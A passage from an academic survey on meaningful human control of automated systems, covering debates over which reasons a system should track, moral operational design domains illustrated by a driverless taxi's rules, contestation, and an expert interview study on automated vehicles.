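By this standard, many items on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale, which orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour, are not reasons. Veluwenkamp says that an intention to steer right is not a reason to steer right, although a related fact, such as the driver's exit being on the right, is. He says that plans, goals, norms and values are not reasons either. Goals, norms and values are useful for understanding control only because they relate to the right kind of reasons. Intentions are close to motivating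 reasons, because people form intentions based on them, but he thinks a system should track neither intentions nor motivating reasons. People's intentions may not match their goals, and their plans may go against the reasons they have, so designers need to know which of these a system should follow.

Veluwenkamp found the same usage in other work. Calvert and colleagues, in a 2018 paper on convoys of lorries, used "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour. Steven Umbrello, in a 2020 paper on smart homes, sometimes equated reasons with intentions and sometimes included objectives, programs and strategies. Umbrello wanted a home's climate control to vary with a person's moral reasoning. Veluwenkamp would replace "reasoning" with "reasons", because people can reason badly.

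Researchers still use "tracking" in this way. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes it as a system's ability to recognise and execute "human moral intentions". *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) explains it as responsiveness to the reasons people give for their decisions, which keeps the system in line with their values and intentions. In *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception*, a car tracks a driver's reason to change lanes smoothly if the driver considers its lane change smooth.

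Kozlovski defends the loose usage, arguing that a single word for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values lets designers include whatever matters in their context. In his example, a car follows its passenger's instructions about the destination but ignores his goal of causing a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane. But the passenger wants both things, so the designer needs some basis for counting one and ignoring the other. The obvious basis is that wanting to hold everyone up is a bad reason for driving slowly, so in practice the loose usage still relies on the distinction it blurs between motives and good reasons.

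A designer who accepts the distinction between good reasons and motives can still ask drivers what they prefer. If a jerky lane change would frighten the driver, that fact counts in favour of a smooth one.

Veluwenkamp argues that both kinds of reason occur at every level of the proximity scale, even though intentions are at the near end and moral norms at the far end. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, and ultimately to do well at work. She can be wrong about either, because the exit may be closed or the early night she is hoping for may make no difference. Veluwenkamp would keep the scale but put only normative reasons on it.

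This would exclude prejudices from the scale, however old or widely shared, because they are not normative reasons. But the change also requires a new account of distance. How distal an intention is depends partly on how long before the behaviour someone formed it, but normative reasons are facts, which nobody forms. Baum and colleagues, who accept the normative reading, offer one account, in which a reason is proximal or distal depending on the scope and timeframe of the action it bears on. For example, a reason to send this particular draft is proximal, while a norm of keeping unpublished work confidential is distal.

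### The argument from responsibility

Veluwenkamp's main argument for the normative reading starts from the theory of responsibility behind the tracking condition. Philosophers developed such theories to explain why some people, such as those under hypnosis or compelled by an addiction, are not in control of what they do. On Fischer and Ravizza's version, these people lack reason-responsiveness.

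A drug addict with an irresistible craving has good reasons to stop taking drugs and go to work, but she cannot act on them. She does have motivating reasons, because she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one. If reason-responsiveness meant acting on one's motives, she would count as being in control, and so would someone under hypnosis. She lacks control because she cannot respond to good, or normative, reasons, so Fischer and Ravizza's theory must be about those. Veluwenkamp concludes that the tracking condition, which gets part of its plausibility from this theory, must be about normative reasons too.

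The original account supports this interpretation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails to track reasons with a person acting under the influence of a potent drug or a phobia. They say that in both cases the human mind has causal control over the behaviour, but not the "rational control" that grounds responsibility.

The addict's case shows only that people must be able to respond to good reasons, not that a system must do what good reasons support on every occasion. Reason-responsiveness is a capacity, so a thief who knows that stealing is wrong and could have refrained is in control and responsible, even though he acts against good reasons. Veluwenkamp advises designers to make a system's behaviour vary with a person's reasons and not with her reasoning, which is closer to the stricter demand that the system always do what good reasons support.

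The argument also assumes that people can have normative reasons independent of their motivations. Reason internalists, such as Bernard Williams, deny this. Veluwenkamp replies in a footnote that internalists who believe all people would have the same motivations under ideal conditions should want systems to track those motivations instead of the actual ones. Other internalists accept that a thoroughly bad person may have no reason to be moral, and he says his paper at least shows them an assumption about reasons on which meaningful human control depends.

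Under the normative reading, a system can do what a good reason supports and still fail to track that reason. Kozlovski mentions software that advises against hiring an applicant because of her skin colour, and it later emerges that she had forged her diploma. He sets such cases aside because the advice is right only by coincidence, but Nozick's test for tracking covers them. The software would still have advised against hiring her if her diploma had been genuine, so it did not track the forgery, which was the good reason to reject her.

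### The conflict with agent-neutral reasons

If systems have to track normative reasons, it becomes less clear whose reasons they track. Veluwenkamp sets out the problem as an argument with three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in attributing responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.

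He concludes that meaningful human control is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone, while an agent-relative reason refers back to the particular person who has it.

Veluwenkamp defends the first premise by arguing that people wanted meaningful human control in order to deal with worries about responsibility. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody should send autonomous weapons to war, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war, and the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine are all unattractive candidates. Veluwenkamp finds two worries here. There may be no appropriate person who is responsible, or there may be one we cannot identify, for instance because so many people worked on the system. He thinks an account of control must deal with both. Suppose an account held that a weapon is under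 meaningful human control if and only if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. This is a worthy aim, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, the account would give us no way to tell who was responsible.

Veluwenkamp supports the second premise by quoting other researchers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wrote that identifying whose reasons a system responds to helps determine who is or could be in control, and to what extent. Calvert and colleagues wrote that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it responds to their intentions. Veluwenkamp finds this idea attractive because it connects a person with an action without requiring a direct causal link.

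The third premise relies on Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. Suppose you have a reason to drive to your mother. If the reason is that she is your mother, it is agent-relative, and a stranger does not have it. If the reason is that the visit would produce happiness, it is agent-neutral. You would have an equally strong reason to visit someone else if that would produce as much happiness, and anyone else who could produce that happiness would have the same reason to.

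Traditional utilitarians, who think we should do whatever maximises happiness, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Some deontologists disagree, saying that each of us has a reason not to steal even if not stealing would lead other people to steal more.

Suppose utilitarianism is true and an automated car is approaching a cyclist. The danger to the cyclist is equally a reason for the operator and the designer to want the car to slow down. In general, the operator has no reasons that the designer lacks. When the car slows down, it responds to a reason they both have, so we cannot tell from its response which of them is responsible.

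Motivating reasons do not have this problem, because each is a particular person's mental state. We can use Nozick's test to find out whether a car responds to its operator's wishes by asking what it would do if she wanted something else and the designer's wishes stayed the same. We cannot vary an agent-neutral reason in this way, because if it stops being a reason for the operator, it also stops being one for the designer.

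The same reason can require different things of different people, as a utilitarian might object. The designer can improve the braking software, for example, while the operator can only press the pedal. This difference matters for responsibility, but it depends on what each of them knew and was able to do, so it concerns the tracing condition more than the tracking condition.

Strictly speaking, the conclusion affects only those who think that all reasons are agent-neutral. But Veluwenkamp observes that most consequentialists who allow exceptions still think a large share of reasons are agent-neutral, and that even some deontologists think many are. On these mixed views, tracking could identify the passenger when a car takes her to her mother's house, but nobody in particular when the car avoids a cyclist. This is a serious limitation because questions of responsibility usually arise when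 a system harms somebody.

### Three ways forward

Veluwenkamp offers three ways to resolve the conflict. One is for supporters of the tracking condition to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. This would preserve tracking's role in attributing responsibility, but it would put them at odds with many moral theories and with the many non-philosophers who accept some form of consequentialism. He adds that many people in the debate already write as if reasons were agent-relative, so they may not see this as a real problem.

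Alternatively, supporters can define tracking in terms of motivating reasons. These belong to particular people whichever moral theory is correct, so the conflict disappears. But supporters would then have to justify the condition without appealing to theories of individual responsibility, because the addict acts on her motives too.

He prefers to give up the second premise. A system would still have to track the relevant normative reasons and facts, but the tracing condition alone would identify the responsible people. On this view, a person would not be a car's controller just because the car tracks their reasons.

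This proposal is hard to reconcile with the argument about the addict, which depended on the link between tracking and responsibility. If tracking plays no part in responsibility, it is unclear why a theory of responsibility should determine which reasons a system should track. The two claims are compatible if responsiveness to good reasons is part of what makes responsibility possible, and we then use tracing to identify who is responsible. But then Veluwenkamp overstates tracing's role when he calls it the "sole determinant of responsibility".

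### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues replied directly in 2026. They agree that a system is not under meaningful control if it responds only to whatever happens to motivate the person it works for, but they think normative reasons can still belong to that person. Their example is again the AI agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence. Before it starts, she writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should consider and when it must hand a decision back to her.

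Many of these considerations come from her roles. As a member of her institution, she has to keep unpublished work confidential, and as a supervisor, she has to make time for her students. These reasons are normative because they hold for her whether or not they motivate her. They are also her own, because even if confidentiality ultimately rests on reasons that everybody has, it enters the agenda only through her roles. Baum and colleagues therefore call the agenda's reasons agent-relative "by construction".

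This is a good answer for one person and her assistant, and Baum and colleagues accept that it restricts the account to cases with such a person. It is less helpful on a motorway, where the driver, the manufacturer and the road authority all have roles that give them a reason to protect cyclists. We could specify different duties for each of them, but then we would know who is responsible from the division of duties, before examining what the car tracks. Even in the correspondence case, we identify the research leader as the person in charge before we work out which reasons the agent should track. Baum and colleagues ground her responsibility in her earlier opportunity to take precautions, and hold that she must answer for the agent's actions even if she is not at fault. This puts them closer to Veluwenkamp's preferred solution than their disagreement with him suggests.

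Their proposal also shows what using the normative reading in practice would require, since no engineer has a complete list of good reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that people reasoning carefully and in good faith may write different agendas for similar tasks, and may be unsure which considerations apply or how to weigh them. They therefore want agendas to be revisable and open to challenge by others. A system built this way tracks somebody's best judgement about good reasons. This is still better than tracking motives, because other people can criticise and correct a judgement, but designers again have to decide whose judgement to use.

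### The commander's unlawful attack

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander whose autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict. She knows this but uses it for an unlawful attack and gains the military advantage she wanted. They say the case satisfies both tracing and tracking. The weapon does not respond to some important moral reasons, but it does respond to the "(wrong) relevant moral reasons" of the person who deploys it. In their view, she is clearly culpable.

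If tracking concerns motivating reasons, this verdict is easy to explain, since the weapon serves the commander's aims. If it concerns normative reasons, the explanation fails, because the presence of civilians would be a strong reason against the attack and the weapon would not respond to it. Anyone who regards tracking as necessary must then say that the weapon is not under meaningful human control, and it would be absurd if this excused the commander.

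Veluwenkamp's preferred solution avoids that result. The commander understands the weapon and knows she is answerable for its use, so tracing makes her responsible. But Veluwenkamp also defines meaningful human control as the kind of control that makes an agent morally responsible, so by his definition she has it over a weapon that does not track normative reasons. He would therefore have to change the definition or stop treating tracking as necessary.

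A more lenient normative reading, which requires only the capacity to respond to good reasons, gives a better result. The system includes the commander as well as the weapon. Before the attack, she could have recognised the danger to civilians as a reason to hold back and acted on it. The system therefore had the capacity to respond to good reasons, and she is responsible because she chose not to. This agrees with the original verdict but explains it differently. But the weapon contributes nothing to this capacity, so an indiscriminate weapon would meet the condition as easily as a discriminating one, provided that a clear-headed commander launches it.

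The strict reading also has a drawback. If a system always had to do what good reasons support, no system that served bad ends could be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that such a system could be. Kozlovski comes close to the strict reading when he calls tracking a form of the "alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems act in line with the right goals and values. A weapon that carries out a wicked order and a weapon that nobody controls would both fail this kind of standard, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

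### The gambler's trip to the casino

Kozlovski objects to the normative reading with a case where the person's motives seem to deserve more weight. A gambling addict tells his automated car to drive him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. Another passenger wants revenge on a neighbour and tells his car to run over the neighbour's flower bed. A car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse both. Kozlovski thinks refusing the second passenger would be entirely sensible, but doubts that the car should refuse the gambler, although the trip is a terrible decision. He asks how we can distinguish the two cases.

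If tracking concerns motivating reasons, a car that drives to the casino tracks the gambler's reasons, but a car that flattens the flowers tracks the vengeful passenger's reasons just as well. A defender of this reading could rule out the second trip by counting the neighbour's wish to keep her flowers, but counting other people's wishes could also block the casino trip, because the gambler's child presumably wants to go to college.

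If tracking concerns normative reasons, the car could be right either to refuse the gambler or to take him to the casino, depending on how the reasons for the trip weigh against the harm to the child. That harm counts heavily, so the simplest verdict is that the car should refuse. But there can be a good reason for the car to take him even if he has no good reason to go, because adults have a right to decide where they go and a car is a poor judge of their private affairs. Neither consideration supports destroying a neighbour's flowers. The case does not refute the normative reading, but a designer who accepts it must still settle most of the moral questions.

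The gambler's addiction makes the case harder to use against Veluwenkamp. If the gambler cannot resist gambling, he is like the drug addict, who acts on her motives without being in control. A car that obeys him would track his motives perfectly without giving him the control that responsibility requires. Perhaps it should obey him anyway, but for some reason other than preserving his control.

The case changes if he is merely reckless and could stay at home. He is then responsible for losing the money, even if the car takes him to the casino. The intuition that the car should obey seems to depend partly on imagining him this way. Kozlovski suggests setting explicit moral limits in advance, so that the car keeps off lawns except in emergencies but does not evaluate a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination.

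## Fixing the relevant reasons in advance

A car can keep off lawns without judging its passenger's motives if people have decided before the trip that it must. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, had already turned this idea into a requirement for designers. People should work out which moral reasons matter in a setting and write them down, and the system should operate only within the limits they set. The Delft University of Technology group included van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp as well as engineers, computer scientists and designers.

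Baum and colleagues give a practical argument for settling the relevant reasons before an AI agent acts. Someone who approves each of the agent's actions gains little by delegating to it, while someone who reviews its actions in bulk may notice a harmful pattern only after the harm. Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. People are worst at monitoring over long periods because their attention drifts. Baum and colleagues therefore put more of the supervisor's work into planning and teaching beforehand, and into learning afterwards.

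### What a system can do and what it ought to do

Engineers already limit automated cars in advance to the conditions in which they have designed the automation to work. *Elements Of Legislation For Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), quoting the SAE standard, calls this set of conditions the operational design domain. It typically covers the type of road, obstacles, weather and other road users, and how the car interacts with them. Outside this domain, a human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues observe that engineers focus on the technical side and on extending the domain, and neglect its wider effects on society.

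They propose adding a moral operational design domain, which covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer can injure a person, but people ought to use it only on nails. Everyone knows this, and the user is responsible unless the hammer is defective. A car's moral domain is less obvious and could include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and making older people more independent. Their other example is software that scores job applicants from video interviews. The employer may want less discrimination and more applicants, while the applicants want control over how they present themselves. These reasons can conflict, so people have to discuss them before the system runs.

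*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) defines the moral domain slightly differently, as the conditions in which a system, given its design, will operate in a morally acceptable way. It uses this definition to argue against an all-or-nothing ban. If an army gave up a robot because people could not control it properly under every condition, soldiers might have to face direct fire in its place. The paper instead proposes restricting the robot's autonomy to contexts specified in advance. This definition describes a set of situations, whereas safety, shorter journeys and independence are reasons. A designer needs the situations to decide where the system may operate and the reasons to decide how it should behave there.

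To write such a domain, designers first model the objects, people and relationships in the setting. They then look for the moral reasons that arise there, using literature, past cases, workshops and interviews, including some with experts. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about people working with robot swarms in a crisis, similarly recommends first deciding on the relevant moral reasons, then including the sensors that the system needs to respond to them. For example, if a car must take extra care near children, it has to detect a pedestrian's height or age as well as position.

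Designers also have to keep the system inside the domain. A geofence can keep a vehicle out of an area, and flight envelope protection blocks pilot commands that would take the aircraft beyond its operating limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think moral limits are the hardest to enforce. Designers could require the probability of a bad outcome to stay below a certain level, but such guarantees may fail outside the laboratory.

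### The four properties

The moral domain is part of the first of four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require:

1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI keeps within it.
2. The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the system and its context.
3. The relevant people and AI have enough ability and authority to control the system, so that the people can act on their responsibility.
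4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property supports tracking most directly, because a system that stays within its moral domain responds to people's understanding of what is appropriate there. It also helps with tracing, because writing the domain down makes people more aware of what they are answerable for.

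The second property supports tracking because the shared representations must include the reasons in the moral domain. If a driver believes the car is in charge while the car operates as if the driver is, both may fail to respond to a cyclist. In hiring, "creativity" has to mean the same thing to employers and applicants as it does in the software, or the software will rank people by a quality nobody asked it to measure.

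The third property lets a person correct the system when it strays. It requires that nobody have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. This supports tracking indirectly, since a driver who notices a reason the car isn't responding to can still make it respond.

The fourth property mainly concerns tracing. It requires records that connect an outcome to the decisions behind it, and people who are aware of their responsibility when they make those decisions. For example, a car that pulls over after detecting an accident should remind its driver of his duty to help. John's car went further and took the controls away from him.

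Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that meaningful human control requires all four of these properties, but that having all four does not guarantee it. Each property comes in degrees, and they leave the question of how much is enough to a detailed study of each setting.

### A moral domain for a driverless taxi

Suppose a city licenses a driverless taxi for paved roads inside its ring road, at up to 50 km/h, except in snow or dense fog. These conditions are its operational design domain. A short moral domain for the taxi might read:

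1. Stay off gardens, pavements and streets closed to cars, except to avoid injuring someone.
2. Leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, and wait behind if there is no room.
3. Do not hold up other traffic without a safety reason, and let joining vehicles in whenever this is safe.
4. Do not ask about, infer or assess a passenger's purpose in going to a lawful destination.
5. Within these limits, follow the passenger's choice of destination, route, stops and driving style.
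6. If rules 1 to 3 conflict, stop where it is safe and call the remote supervisor.

| Passenger's request | How the domain treats it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a casino | The purpose is excluded from judgement, so the taxi goes | 4 |
| Drive over a neighbour's flower bed | Forbidden | 1 |
| Squeeze past a cyclist to catch a train | Forbidden | 2 |
| Crawl along to cause a traffic jam | Forbidden | 3 |
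| Stop for coffee on the way to work | Left to the passenger | 5 |
| Take the longer road by the river | Left to the passenger | 5 |

Rule 4 is stricter than rule 5. The taxi may tell a passenger that stopping for coffee will make her late, but it may not comment on why someone is going to a casino.

The taxi does not need to recognise bad motives, because it won't crawl along whether the passenger wants to cause a jam or just likes the view. It can also easily handle the coffee stop, which was a problem for Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule algorithm. An inspector could test rule 2 by varying how much of a hurry the passenger is in and checking that the taxi always leaves at least 1.5 metres when it passes cyclists.

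However, the 1.5-metre distance is only a proxy for the reason behind the rule, which is that cyclists should be safe and comfortable. In ordinary conditions, a taxi that keeps this distance also keeps cyclists safe and comfortable, just as snow and wolves appeared together in the image classifier's photographs. But if the taxi drives through a deep puddle 1.5 metres from a cyclist, it soaks her without breaking the rule.

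Designers can look for such cases before a car is on the road. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose a five-step method. Developers start with cautious assumptions about what people value. They model each party's goals, beliefs and possible actions in typical encounters, then use simulation or a systematic search to find situations where goals conflict. They show these situations to the people concerned, revise the model and repeat the search. In the paper's cycling example, developers model a car that gives little weight to comfort, so that the search finds passes that are legal but that cyclists would dislike. Cyclists then comment on versions with different light and road surfaces, and may raise concerns about spray, noise or obstruction.

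Rakow and colleagues build the results into a "value-aligned" design domain, which ranks the values and specifies when the car may decide by that ranking and when it must hand over control. They admit it is unclear how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. One suggestion is a quota, for example that environmental concerns take priority over efficient driving for more than half the distance travelled. An inspector could check this, but a car could meet the quota by prioritising the environment on roads where it is hardly at stake and ignoring it elsewhere.

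### Cases nobody foresaw

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundaries of a moral domain will stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and cannot fully quantify it. They argue that people, not the AI, should decide whether and when the system departs from the domain. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* likewise holds that a departure calls for a proper transfer of control and responsibility to people.

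This works best when the taxi can recognise the problem, as when an ambulance can pass only if the taxi turns into a closed side street. Rule 3 forbids holding up the ambulance and rule 1 forbids entering the side street, so the taxi must call the supervisor under rule 6. The city could have written an exception for emergency vehicles if it had thought of this case. Because it did not, the patient has to wait until the supervisor answers.

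The puddle is a harder case because no rule covers spray, so the taxi detects no conflict and calls nobody. If the designers followed the order in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, they may not even have given it a sensor for puddles. A handover rule only covers departures that the system can detect, and the system is least likely to detect the reasons its designers overlooked.

Even when the car recognises a problem, a handover can fail to satisfy the third property. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that a driver with final authority may have stopped following the road or lost some of his driving skill. If the car gives him control at the last second, he has the responsibility without the ability, and could become what they call an "ethical or legal scapegoat". They suggest that the system could move to a fallback state or regain the driver's attention early enough. It could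 also share control with him throughout, which they think would be particularly useful when events move quickly beyond the expected domain. These are sensible precautions, but designers have to choose the fallback in advance too, and stopping, which is usually safe, is the wrong response when an ambulance is behind the car.

### Finding missed reasons through contestation

If designers cannot foresee every relevant reason, other people need a way to raise the missing ones later. *How to gain control and influence algorithms* (Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) proposes contestation, in which people challenge a system's results or design and the designers change the system in response.

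The argument starts from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in the early days of AI. After each action, a logic-based program had to check every fact it stored, because it had no way to determine which ones the action had changed. Philosophers broadened this into the question of how an agent can tell what is relevant.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the question with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls.

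Fixing the moral domain in advance can leave out something important, which was the first robot's mistake, while a car that worked out what was relevant as it drove would risk the second robot's. Kuilman and colleagues think designers can use AI effectively if they restrict it to suitable conditions, and they connect this to the moral design domain. However, they argue that nobody can test a system under all conditions, and that what is relevant changes over time. They mention a navigation system that sent drivers through Californian wildfires, on routes that would have been fine on another day.

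They therefore want everyone who comes into contact with a system, or whom it affects, to be able to contest its design. When someone objects, designers should look for the cause in three places:

- the context, meaning the data and circumstances the system takes into account;
- the goal, or "telos", that it optimises for;
- saliency, meaning which patterns the system can pick out from the data.

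If the soaked cyclist complains, the designers may find that the taxi has no data on puddles, which is a problem of context. The taxi may have the data but be designed only to avoid collisions, in which case the goal is wrong. Or its model may be unable to connect puddles and speed with spray, which is a problem of saliency. Kuilman and colleagues want designers to make this diagnosis themselves, because software that updated itself would again have to identify what was relevant. They also want designers to record such conflicts, so that their successors can see why the system works as it does.

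Contestation also has limits. In the hiring example, rejected applicants have little to contest because they never see their scores and are not told how the software reached them. Rakow and colleagues also want people to be able to report unwanted behaviour, but they warn that developers may be unable to reconstruct a conflict if the car did not log the relevant details. If the taxi ignored a puddle because it did not treat puddles as relevant, it may not have logged the puddle either, which would make a complaint hard to investigate.

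Complaints also often come after the harm. Kuilman and colleagues reply that people can raise conflicts at every stage, including in discussions before the system is in use. That helps only with the conflicts that someone thinks of in time. Waiting for complaints may be acceptable when the harm is minor, such as cyclists getting sprayed with water, but not when a fault could kill someone.

### Who takes part

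Calvert's 2025 paper offers the most general procedure for putting meaningful human control into practice, covering defence and healthcare as well as automated driving. He reviewed work in these three fields, compared meaningful human control with related concepts and consulted six experts on which concepts to include. From this he derived nine principles, including tracking and tracing, the distinction between proximal and distal influence, backup safeguards, continual updating and involving a broad range of stakeholders.

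His framework arranges the parties by their distance from the technology. The device, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. Designers, manufacturers and those who train users are further out, along with the surroundings in which the device operates. Government, regulators and society are furthest away. Designers who apply the framework to a particular system have to specify:

- its parts, and whether each is proximal or distal;
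- who can control it directly, and how well;
- who can influence it from a distance, for example by ordering a software update;
- the chain of control from these people to the device, including any backups;
- how the device will respond to human reasons.

They then adapt the result to their field. They first identify the field's constraints, then decide where people must be able to intervene and how to reduce risks, and finally check the outcome with stakeholders.

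Calvert's framework covers in detail who can influence a system, but it gives much less help with the reasons the system should respond to. He says that the details of tracking are deep in a system's technical design and outside the paper's scope. The reasons "need to be explicitly defined and validated" for each system, and he expects his framework to make this easy. He also requires the involvement of "relevant stakeholders" but gives no rule for identifying them. In his healthcare example, designers consult doctors, hospital administrators, regulators and patient advocacy groups. The list is reasonable, but he does not explain why these groups belong on it or what to do if they disagree.

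Kuilman and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask, "Have we invited the relevant stakeholders?" They note that designers build recommendation systems mostly for adults, although children use them too, and that a child's education and development may matter as well as what the child wants to watch. They also acknowledge that a design process establishes what a group of stakeholders thinks is relevant, which may differ from what is actually relevant.

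Fixing reasons in advance therefore largely moves the question of whose reasons count to the design meeting. This is still worthwhile, because people can read and criticise the taxi's rules before anyone is hurt, whereas they could hardly criticise a judgement the taxi made in traffic. Those at the meeting can also conclude that nobody should use the system at all, a possibility that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly keep open.

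The meeting also has somewhere to start, because the right to draw the boundary plausibly depends on the rule. A passenger has a strong claim to choose her own destination, which supports rules 4 and 5. Rule 2 protects cyclists who never agreed to share the road with driverless taxis, so a manufacturer has no obvious right to decide how close its cars may come to them. An elected authority has a better claim, and Calvert's framework gives governments and regulators the role of setting such constraints. But laws are rarely as detailed as a moral domain has to be, so somebody else usually has to supply the missing detail.

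Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues deliberately leave such choices open because requirements vary between societies and uses. Kuilman and colleagues add that a theory of relevance would leave things out, so designers need a practice they can learn and improve. This is a good argument against a complete list of relevant reasons, but a weaker one against a rule about who may take part. For example, a city could require that every group the taxi might injure have a representative at the meeting, without knowing what those representatives would say.

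Kuilman and colleagues go some way towards such a rule by allowing everyone affected to object, including groups that the designers forgot to invite. But a right to object does not determine who should prevail. If cyclists ask for two metres instead of 1.5, taxi passengers may complain about being stuck behind bicycles for whole journeys. Both complaints go to the designer, who Kuilman and colleagues say must decide how to adapt the system. There may be no change that satisfies everyone.

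## Asking experts which reasons an automated vehicle should respond to

A designer who has to weigh a cyclist's two metres against a passenger's time needs to know which considerations matter on the road, and how much. One way to find out is to ask people who have studied automated driving. Suryana (2026) asked 18 such experts for a doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

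Suryana asked experts partly because philosophers had sorted human reasons into levels but had not said which reasons matter in a particular manoeuvre or which come first when several apply. Engineers had either fixed a car's ethical priorities in advance or trained it to imitate human drivers, which reproduces what people do but leaves out why they do it. Suryana argues that human drivers often know how to act in ordinary traffic because they can interpret the situation and weigh competing considerations, so a car that is to do the same needs an account of those considerations. He also wanted evidence about everyday driving, because much of the research on the ethics of automated cars concerns crashes in which a death is unavoidable.

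### The interviews

Suryana did the study with Calvert and two other colleagues. They approached people in their own professional networks, checked their publications and affiliations, and asked early participants to suggest others. Of the 35 people they contacted, 18 took part. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, in fields such as motion planning, safety testing, human factors, traffic psychology, ethics and law. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. (The dissertation speaks of seven countries, but that is the number for the people contacted.)

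Each interview took place online and was planned to last 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewer read out fixed questions and did not comment on the answers. The interviewer first asked three open questions: what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how these might affect its plan.

The researchers then divided the answers into separate statements. For each statement, they recorded the behaviour the expert wanted, the reason for it, the people associated with that reason, and its level. For example, slowing down near pedestrians is a behaviour, and the safety of vulnerable road users is the reason. If an expert gave no explicit reason, the researchers inferred one from the context.

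The four levels come from the proximity scale, though Suryana calls the most distant one "normative" because it contains norms and values. In Veluwenkamp's use of the term, normative reasons can occur at any level.

Assigning reasons to levels proved difficult. The researchers first coded the same list independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when coders agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Suryana reports 0.77 for the normative level and 0.62 for the tactical level, but only 0.11 to 0.22 for the strategic level and 0.00 to 0.18 for the operational level. Kappa can be low because coders rarely use a category, so the coders may have disagreed less than these figures suggest. They later settled every difference by discussion. Still, people who knew the scale well could not reliably tell on their own whether a reason was strategic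 or operational, and an inspector using the scale would probably do no better. *Processed data from expert interviews on reasons and principles* (2025) contains the agreement figures, but the researchers withheld the recordings for ethical and legal reasons.

### Thirteen categories of reasons

The answers to the open questions produced thirteen categories. Suryana lists the experts behind each category but gives no totals, so the totals in the last column are counted from his lists.

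| Category | What an expert wanted, for example | Levels | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction management | Signal manoeuvres so that others can anticipate them | Normative, strategic, tactical | 9 |
| Safety | Leave extra room where the view is blocked | All four | 8 |
| Rule compliance | Obey traffic signals and signs | Normative, tactical, operational | 6 |
| Fairness | Protect people equally, whatever their wealth | Normative, strategic, tactical | 6 |
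| Social appropriateness | Drive politely and avoid threatening movements | Normative, tactical | 5 |
| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | Strategic, tactical | 4 |
| Efficiency | Avoid hesitation that disrupts traffic | Strategic, tactical | 3 |
| Cultural adaptation | Give way as local people expect | Normative, strategic, tactical | 2 |
| Acceptance | Drive so that passengers remain willing to use the car | Strategic, tactical | 1 |
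| Environmental impact | Keep traffic moving smoothly to save fuel | Normative, strategic | 1 |
| Continuous control | Monitor the surroundings all the time | Operational | 1 |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before handing over | Operational | 1 |
| Vigilance and readiness | Do not rely on the driver to stay alert | Operational | 1 |

The number of experts who mentioned a topic is a poor guide to its importance, because it depends on the question they were asked. Only one expert mentioned control transition here, but five did when later discussing a car stuck behind a cyclist.

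Suryana says that his list of thirteen categories is not exhaustive, and that an empty cell in his table means only that nobody raised the point. The last four interviews added no new category, which he takes as a sign that the main themes had stabilised. That may be true, but five of the categories came from a single expert each, so leaving out one or two people could have shortened the list, and interviewing others might well lengthen it.

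The experts linked these reasons to seven groups: lawmakers and regulators, the general public, local communities, road users, vulnerable road users such as cyclists and pedestrians, the car's occupants, and its designers. They usually linked normative reasons to distant groups such as lawmakers and the public, and more often linked strategic, tactical and operational reasons to occupants and designers. They linked road users to reasons of every kind.

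Suryana regards this pattern as empirical evidence for the proximity scale. It is weak evidence, because the coding scheme already described normative reasons as typically shaped by institutions and strategic reasons as usually attributed to the driver. Coders who followed those descriptions would tend to find the pattern whatever the experts thought.

It is also unclear what connects a group with a reason. Suryana sometimes describes the groups as those the experts referred to when justifying a behaviour, and sometimes as those the behaviour affects. The designers fit neither description well. They are listed beside the warning before a handover because they decide how the car gives it, but the driver is the one who needs it. A designer cannot yet tell from the list whose reasons to track, because it mixes the people who have a reason with the people who must act on it.

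### A car behind a cyclist

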